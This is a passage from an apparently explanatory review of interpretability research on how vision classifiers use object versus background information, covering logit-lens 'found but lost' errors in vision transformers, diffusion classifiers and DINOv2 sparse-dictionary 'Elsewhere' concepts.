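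Using only the crop generally improved accuracy on unusual backgrounds and lowered it on ordinary ones, while the combined method did well on both. This suggests that the classifiers don't fully use whatever separation they carry, since an external detector can still help. However, cropping also enlarges the object, which gives the classifier more detail.

### Finding the object and still getting it wrong

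A classifier can encode the figure perfectly and still rely on the ground if it adds up evidence from both. In a simplified model, the score for a class is

score = evidence from the figure + λ · evidence from the ground

If λ, the weight on the ground, is 0, the network discards the ground, and if it is 1, the network treats the two regions alike. Suppose the figure adds 5 points to the score for "airplane" and 3 to "bus", while a street in the background adds 0 to "airplane" and 4 to "bus" before weighting. The network outputs "airplane" if λ is below 0.5 and "bus" if it is above. A probe's accuracy at separating the two regions doesn't depend on λ. Context usually helps on the training photographs, so training is unlikely to push λ to zero.

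Bersch and colleagues found errors in a base-size vision transformer that fit this description. They applied the network's final classifier to each patch separately (the logit lens) and called an error "found but lost" if many patches pointed to the correct object. In these cases, the patch evidence for the object kept growing through the last layer, but the class token moved away from it. The correct class was still among the network's top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases.

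A simple correction could recover many of these answers. It switched to the network's second choice when the network's confidence was low, the patches supporting the second choice formed a compact cluster, and the top two classes weren't too similar. It fixed 4,277 found-but-lost errors, broke 456 correct answers and raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points. Bersch and colleagues chose the correction's thresholds on the same 75,000 images, so the measured gain is probably somewhat too high. But the same rule, unchanged, also helped other transformers, including one that averages its patches instead of using a class token.

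Found-but-lost errors explain only a small part of the decline with distance. Most of it comes from pictures in which few patches indicate the object's class. The logit lens also measures evidence for a category, not whether a patch is figure or ground. When the network answered confidently and correctly, most patches indicated the object's class by the last layer, presumably including many in the background. Bersch and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish the cause of the errors.

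The background influences the output differently in a diffusion classifier, which uses an image generator to classify pictures. It adds noise to the picture, has the generator remove the noise under each candidate label, and picks the label with the smallest total error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that background regions consistently contributed more error than the object. The score sums the error over all pixels, so a large background can determine the label even when the generator represents the object well.

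Background swaps measure how strongly the background affects a network's answer. Like the comparison of convolutional networks of different depths, they can't show whether a figure-ground signal controls that influence. A direct test would alter a trained classifier's internal signal so that background patches are represented as figure, then check whether the background affects the answer more. The interventions on border-ownership units in PredNet and on the binding signal in DINOv2 come closest, but they involve different signals and outputs.

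### Features that are active everywhere except on the object

Sparse dictionaries offer a more detailed look at what a classifier could use. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained one on the final vectors of a base-size DINOv2 network for 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. It approximates each vector a as

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂₀₀₀d₃₂₀₀₀

where each d is a fixed direction, called a concept, and each z says how active that concept is. Only about eight of the 32,000 concepts are active in any one vector, which makes them easier to interpret than the vector's 768 numbers.

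DINOv2 has no classifier, so Fel and colleagues used a linear readout trained on its vectors. If the readout's weights for "rabbit" are r, concept k contributes zₖ(dₖ · r) to the rabbit score, and its importance is its average contribution over many pictures. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, the three most important concepts included what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept, which was active over much of the picture but not on the animal. For segmentation, the 50 most important concepts all followed the outlines of objects.

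An Elsewhere concept is active around an object, but only when the object is present. Fel and colleagues showed this by covering random parts of a picture and recording how active the concept remained, using 8,000 runs of the network per explanation. Covering the animal in the picture affected the concept's activity most. They interpret the concept as meaning roughly "the object exists, but not here". A heatmap of where the concept is active would wrongly suggest that the readout relies on the background's content.

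This experiment shows that the picture affects the concept, but not that the concept affects the output. The concept's importance for classification comes from the calculation, not from switching the concept off and measuring the loss of accuracy. For a linear readout, the calculation gives the exact change in a class's score from setting zₖ to zero, but not how many answers would change, because other concepts may carry the same information. The readout was also added after training, so its use of the concept doesn't show that DINOv2 uses the concept for its own training task.

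The dictionary may also exaggerate the gap over the object. Suppose DINOv2 adds a general "rabbit present" signal to every patch. On the grass, the dictionary has to use a separate concept to represent that signal. On the rabbit, more specific concepts for ears and fur may already include it, so with only about eight concepts available, the dictionary may leave out the general one. Measuring a · d directly for the Elsewhere direction d would help test this. If the value were as high on the rabbit as on the grass, the signal would indicate that a rabbit is present but not where it is.
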